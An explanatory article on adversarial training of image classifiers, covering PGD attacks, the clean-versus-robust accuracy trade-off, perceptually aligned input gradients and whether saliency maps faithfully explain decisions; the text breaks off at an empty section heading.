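# How adversarially trained networks differ from standard ones: readable gradients, smooth interpolation and what they reveal

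## Standard and adversarially trained networks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and match human accuracy on some benchmarks. However, someone who knows the network can make it give a wrong answer with high confidence by changing a picture so slightly that no person notices. The best-studied remedy is adversarial training, which replaces each training picture with the most damaging slight alteration that a search can find.

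Researchers developed adversarial training to make classifiers harder to fool, but it also changes them in ways with no obvious link to security. In an adversarially trained network, the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels outlines the object, and large adversarial changes to a picture add recognisable features of another category. The internal activations also retain enough information to reconstruct the picture, and one picture can be turned into another through smooth, plausible intermediate steps. Networks trained in the ordinary way show these properties weakly or not at all.

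### Pictures as vectors, and two kinds of gradient

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 in all. Each value runs from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which makes one brightness step equal to 1/255. The whole list, written $x$, is a point in a space with one dimension per value (784 or 3,072 in these examples), and altering the image moves the point.

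This research often uses four image datasets. MNIST contains 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's animal classes into broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The paper lists nine groups but gives the total as eight.

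A neural network passes $x$ through a series of layers. Each layer is a fairly simple function with adjustable numbers called weights, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The last layer produces one number $z_k$ for each class $k$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_c \exp(z_c)}$$

The network's prediction is the class with the highest probability. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

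A gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each of a set of numbers increases. Ordinary training uses the gradient over the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$. The images stay fixed, and each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient over the pixels, $\nabla_x L$, is called the input gradient. It is calculated in the same way, but with the weights fixed, and it shows how slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would change the loss. It has one entry per pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture the same size as the original.

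Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small over images and labels drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

In practice, the average is over a finite training set. A standard network is one trained this way on only unaltered images.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used the input gradient to search for a tiny change that would make a trained network misclassify a picture, and found one almost every time. In one set of unrelated photographs, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich". The altered images also tended to fool other networks, including some trained on different data, so the fault was not specific to one training run. They also found that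 individual units in the high layers seemed no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

An exact definition needs a measure of "tiny". Let $\delta$ be the perturbation, that is, the list of changes to the pixel values, so that the altered image is $x + \delta$. Two measures dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's ordinary length as a vector. The limit ε is the largest norm that an attacker may use. On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, so every value can change by up to eight brightness steps, about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values change by that much, the ℓ2 norm is about 1.74. This exceeds a common ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which would still allow one value to change by half the range if the others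 stayed fixed.

Why should such small changes matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the fact that networks behave in a largely linear way. For a linear function, many small effects simply add up. Their attack takes one step, moving every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

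Suppose that each of the 3,072 derivatives has size 0.05, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. If the loss were exactly linear, a step of 8/255 would raise it by $0.0314 \times 3{,}072 \times 0.05 \approx 4.8$, enough to reduce the probability of the correct class from 95% to below 1%. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, typically shifting the loss by less than 0.1. This fits the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), which stresses that networks withstand a good deal of random noise but very little deliberate perturbation.

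### Adversarial training, step by step

Goodfellow and colleagues already put their one-step examples into the training set, and reduced a network's error on MNIST by doing so. The version that became standard is due to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They changed the training objective itself:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

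The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation with the highest loss for a given image and the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds weights that make this highest loss small on average. If training could drive the objective to nearly zero, no permitted perturbation would fool the network.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and returns to the permitted region after each one. PGD increases the loss by descending its negative. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they used seven steps of size 2 and limited the change to each pixel to 8.

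1. Take a batch of training images and add a random amount between −8 and +8 to every pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient at the altered images, and move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring back to the limit any value that now lies more than 8 from the original.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been seven of each.
5. Compute the gradient over the weights at the final altered images, with their original labels, and update the weights to lower the loss.

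The network never trains on a fixed stock of adversarial examples. The weights change after every batch, so the search has to start afresh each time. In symbols, with α for the step size, a single PGD step under an ℓ∞ limit is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y))\big)$$

Here is that step for three invented pixel values:

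| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 200 |
| Perturbation at the random start | +7 | −3 | +1 |
| Input gradient | +0.004 | −0.020 | −0.0001 |
| Step of size 2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Perturbation after the step | +9 | −5 | −1 |
| Perturbation after projection | +8 | −5 | −1 |
| New value | 128 | 59 | 199 |

Pixel A overshoots the limit, and the projection returns it to +8. Pixel C moves as far as pixel B, although its derivative is 200 times smaller, because the step uses only the derivative's sign. Under an ℓ2 limit, the step is the gradient scaled to a fixed length, so pixels with larger derivatives move more. The projection then shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds ε.

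This procedure could fail if PGD gets stuck at a poor local maximum and misses much worse perturbations. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks won't find anything much worse, though there could still be a rare, isolated perturbation that such attacks miss.

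The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the true maximum is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here because real networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

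The result of adversarial training also depends on the strength of the attack and the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at a large ε, the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples the attack produces and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn the task from unaltered images.

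Adversarial training takes much more compute than standard training because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. With a ten-step attack, a training iteration takes about nine times as much compute as a standard one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

### The price in accuracy

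Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the limit. A robust network is one with high robust accuracy, whatever method produced it, and adversarial training is the usual method. Tsipras and colleagues measured both numbers on CIFAR-10, using the same ℓ∞ limit for training and for the attack:

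| Limit ε | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Robust accuracy, standard | Robust accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

Under attack at 8/255, the standard network classifies 0.00% of images correctly, whereas random guessing among the ten classes would get 10% right. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy to 41.93% but lowers clean accuracy by 12.6 points. The adversarially trained network is robust only by comparison, since it still misclassifies more than half of the attacked images.

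Withholding unaltered images during training explains only part of the loss of clean accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on an even mix of unaltered and adversarial images at 8/255, clean accuracy rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. They found, however, that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, most clearly on MNIST. They also proved that clean and robust accuracy must conflict for some kinds of data.

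For years, published robustness figures were unreliable because researchers tested their defences against weak attacks, and the defences failed when others attacked them properly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, addresses this by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every network and by accepting stronger attack results from outside evaluators. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network with a 20-step PGD attack; the leaderboard lists 44.04%.

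In April 2026, the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a very large network from 2024 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images. A modified version of it reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, so Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls that version the most robust. But an attack adapted to the modification lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it second on RobustBench. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the original network first.

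The record network's clean accuracy is close to the 94.78% of the standard network that RobustBench lists for comparison, but still well below the 99.5% that the best standard classifiers reach on CIFAR-10. Across the 98 robust networks that Bunzel compared at this limit, clean accuracy averaged 12.0 points below that 99.5%, and 7.6 points below standard networks of the same or a similar design.

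More computing power alone is unlikely to raise robust accuracy to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs, varying the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data, and the curves level off near 90%. They also asked people to classify altered images that their best network had misclassified. From this small study, they estimated that human accuracy under attack is also about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their original label. A perturbation of 8/255 usually doesn't stop a person from classifying an image correctly, but on images of only 32 by 32 pixels it sometimes changes what the picture shows.

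### From a defence to an object of study

Until 2018 most researchers treated adversarial training as a defence and judged it by robust accuracy. In May of that year, Tsipras and colleagues circulated the first version of their paper under the title *There Is No Free Lunch in Adversarial Robustness (But There Are Unexpected Benefits)*. They found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy but produced networks whose gradients and adversarial examples made sense to people. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez had earlier seen more readable gradients in networks trained with a penalty on the size of the input gradient.

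Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that the gradients become readable because adversarial training gives a network one of the invariances of human vision. People don't notice changes of a few brightness steps, and the network learns to disregard them too. On this account, the choice of permitted perturbations brings a little knowledge about human perception into the training. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments exploratory and did not test the conjecture. The min-max objective has no term for how an input gradient looks, and a network could in principle ignore small perturbations and still have gradients that mean nothing to a person.

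## Input gradients that show the object

Tsipras and colleagues plotted input gradients as images and found that the gradients of their standard networks looked like random noise, while those of their adversarially trained networks followed the edges and other visible features of the object. Later researchers called this property "perceptually aligned gradients". In its simplest sense, a network has the property if people can recognise the object in a raw plot of $\nabla_x L$. This definition relies on a viewer's judgement and sets no threshold, so researchers have looked for a numerical measure instead.

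### From derivatives to a picture

Derivatives can be positive or negative and vary greatly in size, so plotting them requires choosing how to convert them to colours. For MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues coloured positive derivatives blue and negative ones red. For CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, they clipped the derivatives to within three standard deviations of their mean and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They did no other processing, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get anything recognisable from a standard network's gradients.

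Clipping keeps a few extreme values from making the rest of the plot almost uniformly grey. If the most extreme derivatives lay 50 standard deviations on either side of the mean, a pixel one standard deviation above the mean would differ from mid-grey by only 1% of the brightness range without clipping, compared with about 17% with it. Rescaling discards the gradient's overall size, so two gradients with the same pattern produce identical plots even if one is 100 times larger. Robust networks tend to have smaller gradients, but that alone can't explain why their plots look different.

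The robust networks were trained with ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 on MNIST, 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, or with comparable ℓ2 limits. Tsipras and colleagues also plotted gradients for ten randomly chosen images, so they hadn't just picked the best cases. But they reported no measurement of readability and no test with outside viewers.

Others have since seen the same thing in different settings. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) trained a network without class labels so that its output kept as much information as possible about the image, even under attack. The gradients of that objective looked much less noisy than those of a network trained without the attack, although they too judged this by eye. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports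 that the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face.

Some researchers now use robust networks as tools because of this property. The method in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) looks for a plausible change to an image that would alter a classifier's decision. It measures distances between images with a separate, adversarially trained network, which steers the search towards changes that people can see.

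### Three findings under one name

The term has become ambiguous. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, identified three findings that go by the same name:

- **Relevant regions.** The input gradient, plotted as it stands, highlights the parts of the image that matter to a person. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, use the term in this way.
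- **Generated features.** Repeated steps along the gradient of a class's logit add recognisable features of that class to the image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, coined the term for this effect. In a standard network, the same steps only make the image look grainier.
- **Sharper averages.** Averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of an image gives a clearer map than the gradient of the image itself, even in a standard network.

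The averaging method is SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SmoothGrad*. They argued that raw gradients look noisy because the derivative of a logit fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. Its value at one exact point then reveals little about how the network behaves nearby. SmoothGrad replaces that value with an average over $n$ copies of the image, each with different random noise $\eta_i$:

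$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x z_k(x+\eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got good results with about 50 copies and a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the image's range of pixel values. If the fluctuations were independent from copy to copy, averaging 50 of them would shrink them about sevenfold. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), some noise also remains in the average because the random noise added to the copies pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, where the network's gradients mean little. A completely black pixel, for example, gets a negative value in about half of the copies.

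SmoothGrad is related to robustness because the average of the gradients is also the gradient of an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\nabla_x z_k(x+\eta)\big] = \nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_k(x+\eta)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary input gradient of a new classifier, whose output at $x$ is the original network's average output on noisy copies of $x$. Building such a classifier is one way to obtain robustness, called randomized smoothing, and Kaur and colleagues found generated features in networks of this kind. A standard network can therefore have a clear SmoothGrad map even if its own gradients are noisy, because the map shows the gradient of the averaged classifier.

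The findings need not occur together. For example, a gradient that reproduced all the edges in a photograph, whatever the class, would highlight the object, but following it would only sharpen or blur the picture, not add class features such as a beak or a wheel.

### Alignment in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed quantifying the first of these findings by measuring how similar a saliency map is to the image itself. A saliency map is an input gradient displayed as a picture, and they used the gradient of the predicted class's logit.

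The measure comes from the simplest classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the products and predicts one of two classes from the sign of the total. This total is the inner product $\langle x, z\rangle = \sum_i x_i z_i$, where $z$ is now the vector of weights, so its gradient with respect to $x$ is $z$. The decision boundary is the set of images for which the total is zero.

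How far is $x$ from that boundary? A perturbation $e$ changes the total by $\langle e, z\rangle$. For a given length, the change is largest when $e$ points along $z$ or directly against it, and then its size is $\|e\|\,\|z\|$. Reaching the boundary requires a change of $|\langle x,z\rangle|$, so the shortest perturbation that does it has length

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\|z\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\varphi|$$

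where all lengths are ℓ2 norms and φ is the angle between the image and the weights. This distance is the classifier's robustness at $x$. It depends on how closely the gradient resembles the image, up to a change of sign. For any classifier, with $g$ for the gradient of the predicted class's logit, Etmann and colleagues call the corresponding quantity the alignment:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|}$$

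Take an "image" of two pixels, $x = (4, 3)$, and two classifiers that both assign it to the positive class:

| | Weights (2, 1) | Weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product with the image | 11 | 1 |
| Length of the weight vector | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| Angle between image and weights | 10° | 82° |
| Alignment, and distance to the boundary | 4.92 | 0.71 |
| Shortest change that reaches the boundary | (−4.4, −2.2) | (−0.5, +0.5) |

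The first classifier's gradient looks like the image because both entries are positive and the first is larger. An attacker has to remove nearly the whole image to change the decision. The second classifier relies on a small difference between the pixels, which an attacker can erase by changing each pixel by half a unit. Multiplying either weight vector by ten would not change the alignment or the distance.

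The equality fails when the classifier adds a constant $b$, called a bias, to the total. The distance becomes $|\langle x,z\rangle + b|/\|z\|$, while the alignment stays the same. A bias of 6 raises the second classifier's distance to 4.95, and a bias of −10 lowers the first classifier's distance to 0.45, so the less aligned classifier is now more robust.

### The bound for ReLU networks

Most of the image classifiers in this research use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear in pieces. Around almost any image there is a region, perhaps a tiny one, in which every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Etmann and colleagues write the logit of class $k$ as

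$$z_k(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x z_k(x)\rangle + \beta_k(x)$$

where $\beta_k$ collects the effect of all the biases in the network. They then estimate the distance to the boundary as if the local piece extended all the way there. For each rival class, they divide the gap between its logit and the predicted class's logit by the length of the gap's gradient. The smallest result is the linearised robustness, $\tilde\rho(x)$.

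Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the gap for the rival that gives this smallest value, and let $\beta^\dagger$ be the difference between the two classes' bias terms. The bound is

$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \|x\|\left\|\frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|}-\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right\| + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}$$

If the last two terms are small, a network that is robust at $x$ must have a gradient that resembles $x$. The middle term is large when the features that favour the predicted class differ from those that separate it from the runner-up class. The last term is large when the biases account for much of the gap between the two logits. If the image and its gradient are nearly perpendicular, the right-hand side can far exceed the true distance even when neither term is very large.

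The bound also does not guarantee that a network with high alignment is robust. The two-pixel classifier with a bias of −10 is a counterexample.

### Medians and single images

To test the relationship, Etmann and colleagues needed networks that differed in robustness but in little else. Instead of adversarial training, they added a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|^2$$

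A larger penalty strength λ makes the network less sensitive to small changes. The MNIST experiments used 16 small networks, with λ from 10 to 180,000. The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, fine-tuned for 35 epochs at each of seven values of λ between $10^4$ and $10^7$.

They then attacked 1,000 validation images per network in three ways and recorded the size of the perturbation needed. The simplest attack searched in a straight line along the loss gradient. The second was PGD under an ℓ2 limit, and the third was Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's optimisation method for finding the closest adversarial example. The last two consistently found smaller perturbations, but all three led to the same conclusions. The linearised estimate agreed closely with the Carlini–Wagner distances, even though the linear pieces rarely extend as far as the boundary.

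Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, but levelled off after an initial rise on MNIST. Etmann and colleagues traced the levelling off to the biases. Up to a median linearised robustness of about 2.4, the inner product of the image and $g^\dagger$ accounts for almost all of the gap between the two leading logits. Beyond that point its share quickly falls below half, so the networks become more robust without their gradients becoming more like the image.

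The results for single images fit the theory less well. Within one MNIST network, images with higher alignment were also further from the boundary, but within the ImageNet networks, alignment and distance had no visible correlation.

On ImageNet, the median alignment rises with a network's robustness even though the link is absent image by image. This can happen because alignment uses the absolute value of the inner product. The signed value had a median of about zero, so the gradient was about as likely to resemble a photographic negative of the image as the image itself. In the more robust networks, the signed values spread further from zero in both directions, which raised the median absolute value. The ImageNet result therefore supports the claim that more robust networks have gradients that share more structure with the image, but it gives no way to tell which images a network classifies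 robustly.

Etmann and colleagues concluded that the link between robustness and alignment is strongest where a network behaves most like a linear classifier. On ImageNet, alignment made up a growing part of the bound as λ increased, so the penalty probably made the networks more linear as well as more robust. It is therefore hard to attribute the rise in alignment to robustness alone. Etmann and colleagues also used only one method to make networks robust, and asked whether a different norm would change the results.

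### Sparsity and the choice of norm

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) found in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that the norm does matter for one aspect of readability, the sparsity of the gradient. A gradient is sparse if most of its entries are zero or close to it, so the few large ones stand out against an even background.

Training against an ℓ∞ attacker is expected to make input gradients sparse. When the loss is roughly linear, the one-step attack raises it by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which is its ℓ1 norm. Training against this attack therefore acts like a penalty on the ℓ1 norm, and such penalties are known to push many entries to exactly zero. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can raise the loss by ε times the gradient's ordinary length, and penalising that length shrinks the gradient without favouring zeros.

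Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a close variant of adversarial training. As the dataset and the hidden layer grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, those with the smallest sum of the gradient's average ℓ1 norm and a measure of the network's complexity. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, so they also measured gradients in ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

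Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit lowered the average ℓ1 norm of input gradients and increased the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold, even at small limits that hardly affected clean accuracy. The larger share alone doesn't show that the gradients became sparser, since shrinking a whole gradient also moves more entries below the threshold. But Lunk and colleagues also used Hoyer sparsity, which compares the ℓ1 norm with the ℓ2 norm and so ignores overall size. Hoyer sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ limit too, but not with ℓ2 adversarial training.

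Sparsity can't fully explain why gradients are readable. A few bright dots scattered at random would be sparse but unreadable, and Srinivas and colleagues found perceptually aligned gradients in networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. They judged alignment by comparing the gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of the score. On that measure, moderately robust networks had the best gradients and the most robust ones did worse, whereas the median alignment Etmann measured on ImageNet kept rising with robustness.

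### Cases that mislead the measure

Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of zero. They add nothing to the inner product, but their derivatives still add to the gradient's length. For example, three pixels might have values (1, 1, 0), where the last lies in the gap at the top of a handwritten 4. Ink there would turn the digit into a 9, so a good classifier should be sensitive to it. A gradient of (1, 1, 0) shows no sensitivity to the gap and has an alignment of 1.41. With a gradient of (1, 1, −1), ink in the gap correctly lowers the score for a 4, but the alignment is only 1.15. Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that alignment does not track interpretability on such images. Smilkov and colleagues noted a similar problem with the common practice of multiplying a saliency map by the image, which removes black pixels from the map however important they are.

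Colour normalisation causes a different problem. Before an image enters a network, software usually subtracts an average value from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. For example, subtracting 3 from each value turns the two-pixel image (4, 3) into (1, 0). Adding a bias of 9 to the classifier with weights (2, 1) keeps its decisions, gradient and distance to the boundary unchanged, but its alignment still drops from 4.92 to 0.89. Alignment values are therefore comparable only between networks that receive images in the same format. Centring both the image and the gradient and scaling the image to length one would turn alignment into the absolute value of their correlation. This would remove the effect of a uniform shift in brightness, but not of different shifts to red, green and blue.

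The most troublesome case is a gradient that just copies the image's edges. Srinivas and colleagues note that some methods for explaining classifiers produce striking maps that don't depend on the network's behaviour at all. Even a true logit gradient can do this. Let $h(x)$ be half the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Its gradient is an edge map. For a row of pixels (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), it is (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0). Adding a large multiple of $h(x)$ to every logit of a standard network doesn't change any of its probabilities, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The network is therefore exactly as easy to fool as before, but the gradient of each logit now shows the edges of whatever is in the picture. In the eight-pixel example, the edge map's alignment is 1, half of the highest possible value. In an image with thousands of pixels,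 a random gradient would typically reach only 1% or 2% of the highest possible value.

This trick doesn't work on the gradient of the gap between two logits or on the loss gradient, because the added term cancels in both. It therefore can't explain the loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues plotted. With either gradient, though, any resemblance to the image raises alignment, so an outline of the whole scene can score well whether or not those edges help the network tell a dog from a cat.

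## Whether readable gradients explain the decision

A readable gradient map, one that looks sensible to a person, explains a network's decision only if it is also faithful, meaning that it identifies the pixels on which the decision depends. Suppose a classifier diagnoses melanoma from a photograph of skin, and its gradient map highlights the mole and little else. A doctor can conclude from the map that the classifier based its diagnosis on the mole only if the map is faithful. A map that outlined every object in every picture would be readable but not faithful. If a network relied on faint background texture, a faithful map would look like noise.

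Treating a readable gradient as an explanation requires three assumptions. The first is that the gradient reflects what the network learned, rather than just the contents of the image. The second is that the network's decisions determine the gradient, since otherwise two networks that always make the same decisions could have entirely different gradients. The third is that the pixels with the largest derivatives matter most to the decision.

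### Maps that outlive the training

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the other, they trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. It reached over 95% accuracy on its training set by memorising it, but could only guess on new images. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what the original network learned about the classes.

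They applied the tests to an ImageNet classifier and to smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Plain input gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which makes sharper pictures by discarding negative values as the gradient passes back through each ReLU unit, gave nearly the same map even when every weight was random. When the gradient was multiplied by the image, the signed values lost their correlation with the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird, which came from the image itself, stayed visible as several more blocks of layers were randomized.

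An edge detector, a simple image filter that needs no network or training, produces very similar pictures. Adebayo and colleagues also showed how an untrained network can act like one. Their example network slides a single 3-by-3 filter across a greyscale image, applies the ReLU function and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearest ReLU units are active. Within a uniform area, the same units are active around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. The pattern of active units can change at an edge, which changes the derivative. Even a random filter can therefore give a gradient with visible edges.

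These were all standard networks. Robust networks pass a similar check, because a standard and a robust network of the same design give very different gradient maps for the same image, so the difference must come from the weights. This is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still not identify the pixels that the network uses.

The tests are also less decisive than they first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of weight randomisation depend on the kind of images used. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers still use weight randomisation to check new designs, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

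### Identical decisions with different gradients

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out what this means for saliency maps. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to every logit. The probabilities stay the same because the extra factor cancels:

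$$\frac{\exp(z_k(x)+g(x))}{\sum_c \exp(z_c(x)+g(x))} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\exp(z_k(x))}{e^{g(x)}\sum_c \exp(z_c(x))} = p_k(x)$$

But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla_x z_k$ to $\nabla_x z_k + \nabla_x g$. Since $g$ can be anything, so can the gradient of any one logit. For example, $g$ could add an edge map to the gradients of a standard network.

For example, take images with two pixels, A and B, and a classifier that decides between "dog" and "cat" using only pixel A. Its dog logit is $2x_A$ and its cat logit is always zero. Now add $g(x) = 5x_B - 2x_A$ to both. For the image in which both pixels have the value 1, the results are:

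| | Original classifier | After adding $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | $2x_A = 2$ | $5x_B = 5$ |
| Cat logit | $0$ | $5x_B - 2x_A = 3$ |
| Probability of "dog" | 88% | 88% |
| Gradient of the dog logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of the gap between the logits | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of the loss, if the label is "dog" | (−0.24, 0) | (−0.24, 0) |

The two classifiers agree on every possible image, and pixel B doesn't affect either one's probabilities. Yet the gradient of the second classifier's dog score puts all the weight on pixel B and none on pixel A.

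As with the edge map, $g$ cancels in the gradient of the gap between two logits and in the loss gradient. It also cancels in the gradient of a probability. With cross-entropy, the loss gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -\nabla_x z_y + \sum_c p_c \nabla_x z_c$$

Adding $\nabla_x g$ to every logit's gradient contributes $-\nabla_x g$ through the first term and, because the probabilities add up to one, $+\nabla_x g$ through the second, so the two contributions cancel. The argument does apply to the many saliency methods that use a single logit, including SmoothGrad in its usual form.

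Srinivas and Fleuret noted that a tiny, very rapid ripple in the loss can change its gradients greatly. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_B)$ to the loss in the example would change its value by at most 0.001, but the derivative for pixel B could then be anything from −10 to 10. The worst loss within the perturbation limit would also change by at most 0.001, so the ripple would barely affect robustness. A robust network could therefore have meaningless loss gradients. Loss gradients are also close to zero when the network is very confident, so slight irregularities left over from training can swamp them.

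These constructions show that a network's decisions don't determine its gradients. Whether ordinary training produces misleading gradients has to be tested by experiment. Srinivas and Fleuret compared a standard network with one trained with a penalty on the size of its logit gradients, using CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured how accurate the network remained. The penalised network's maps were better at identifying pixels that its own decisions didn't need.

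More surprisingly, the penalised network's maps were better than the standard network's own maps at finding pixels that the standard network did not need. One likely reason is that the penalised network's maps show where the object is, and most accurate classifiers depend on the object. A map can therefore predict fairly well which pixels a network needs without containing any information about how that particular network works.

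### Removing pixels and retraining

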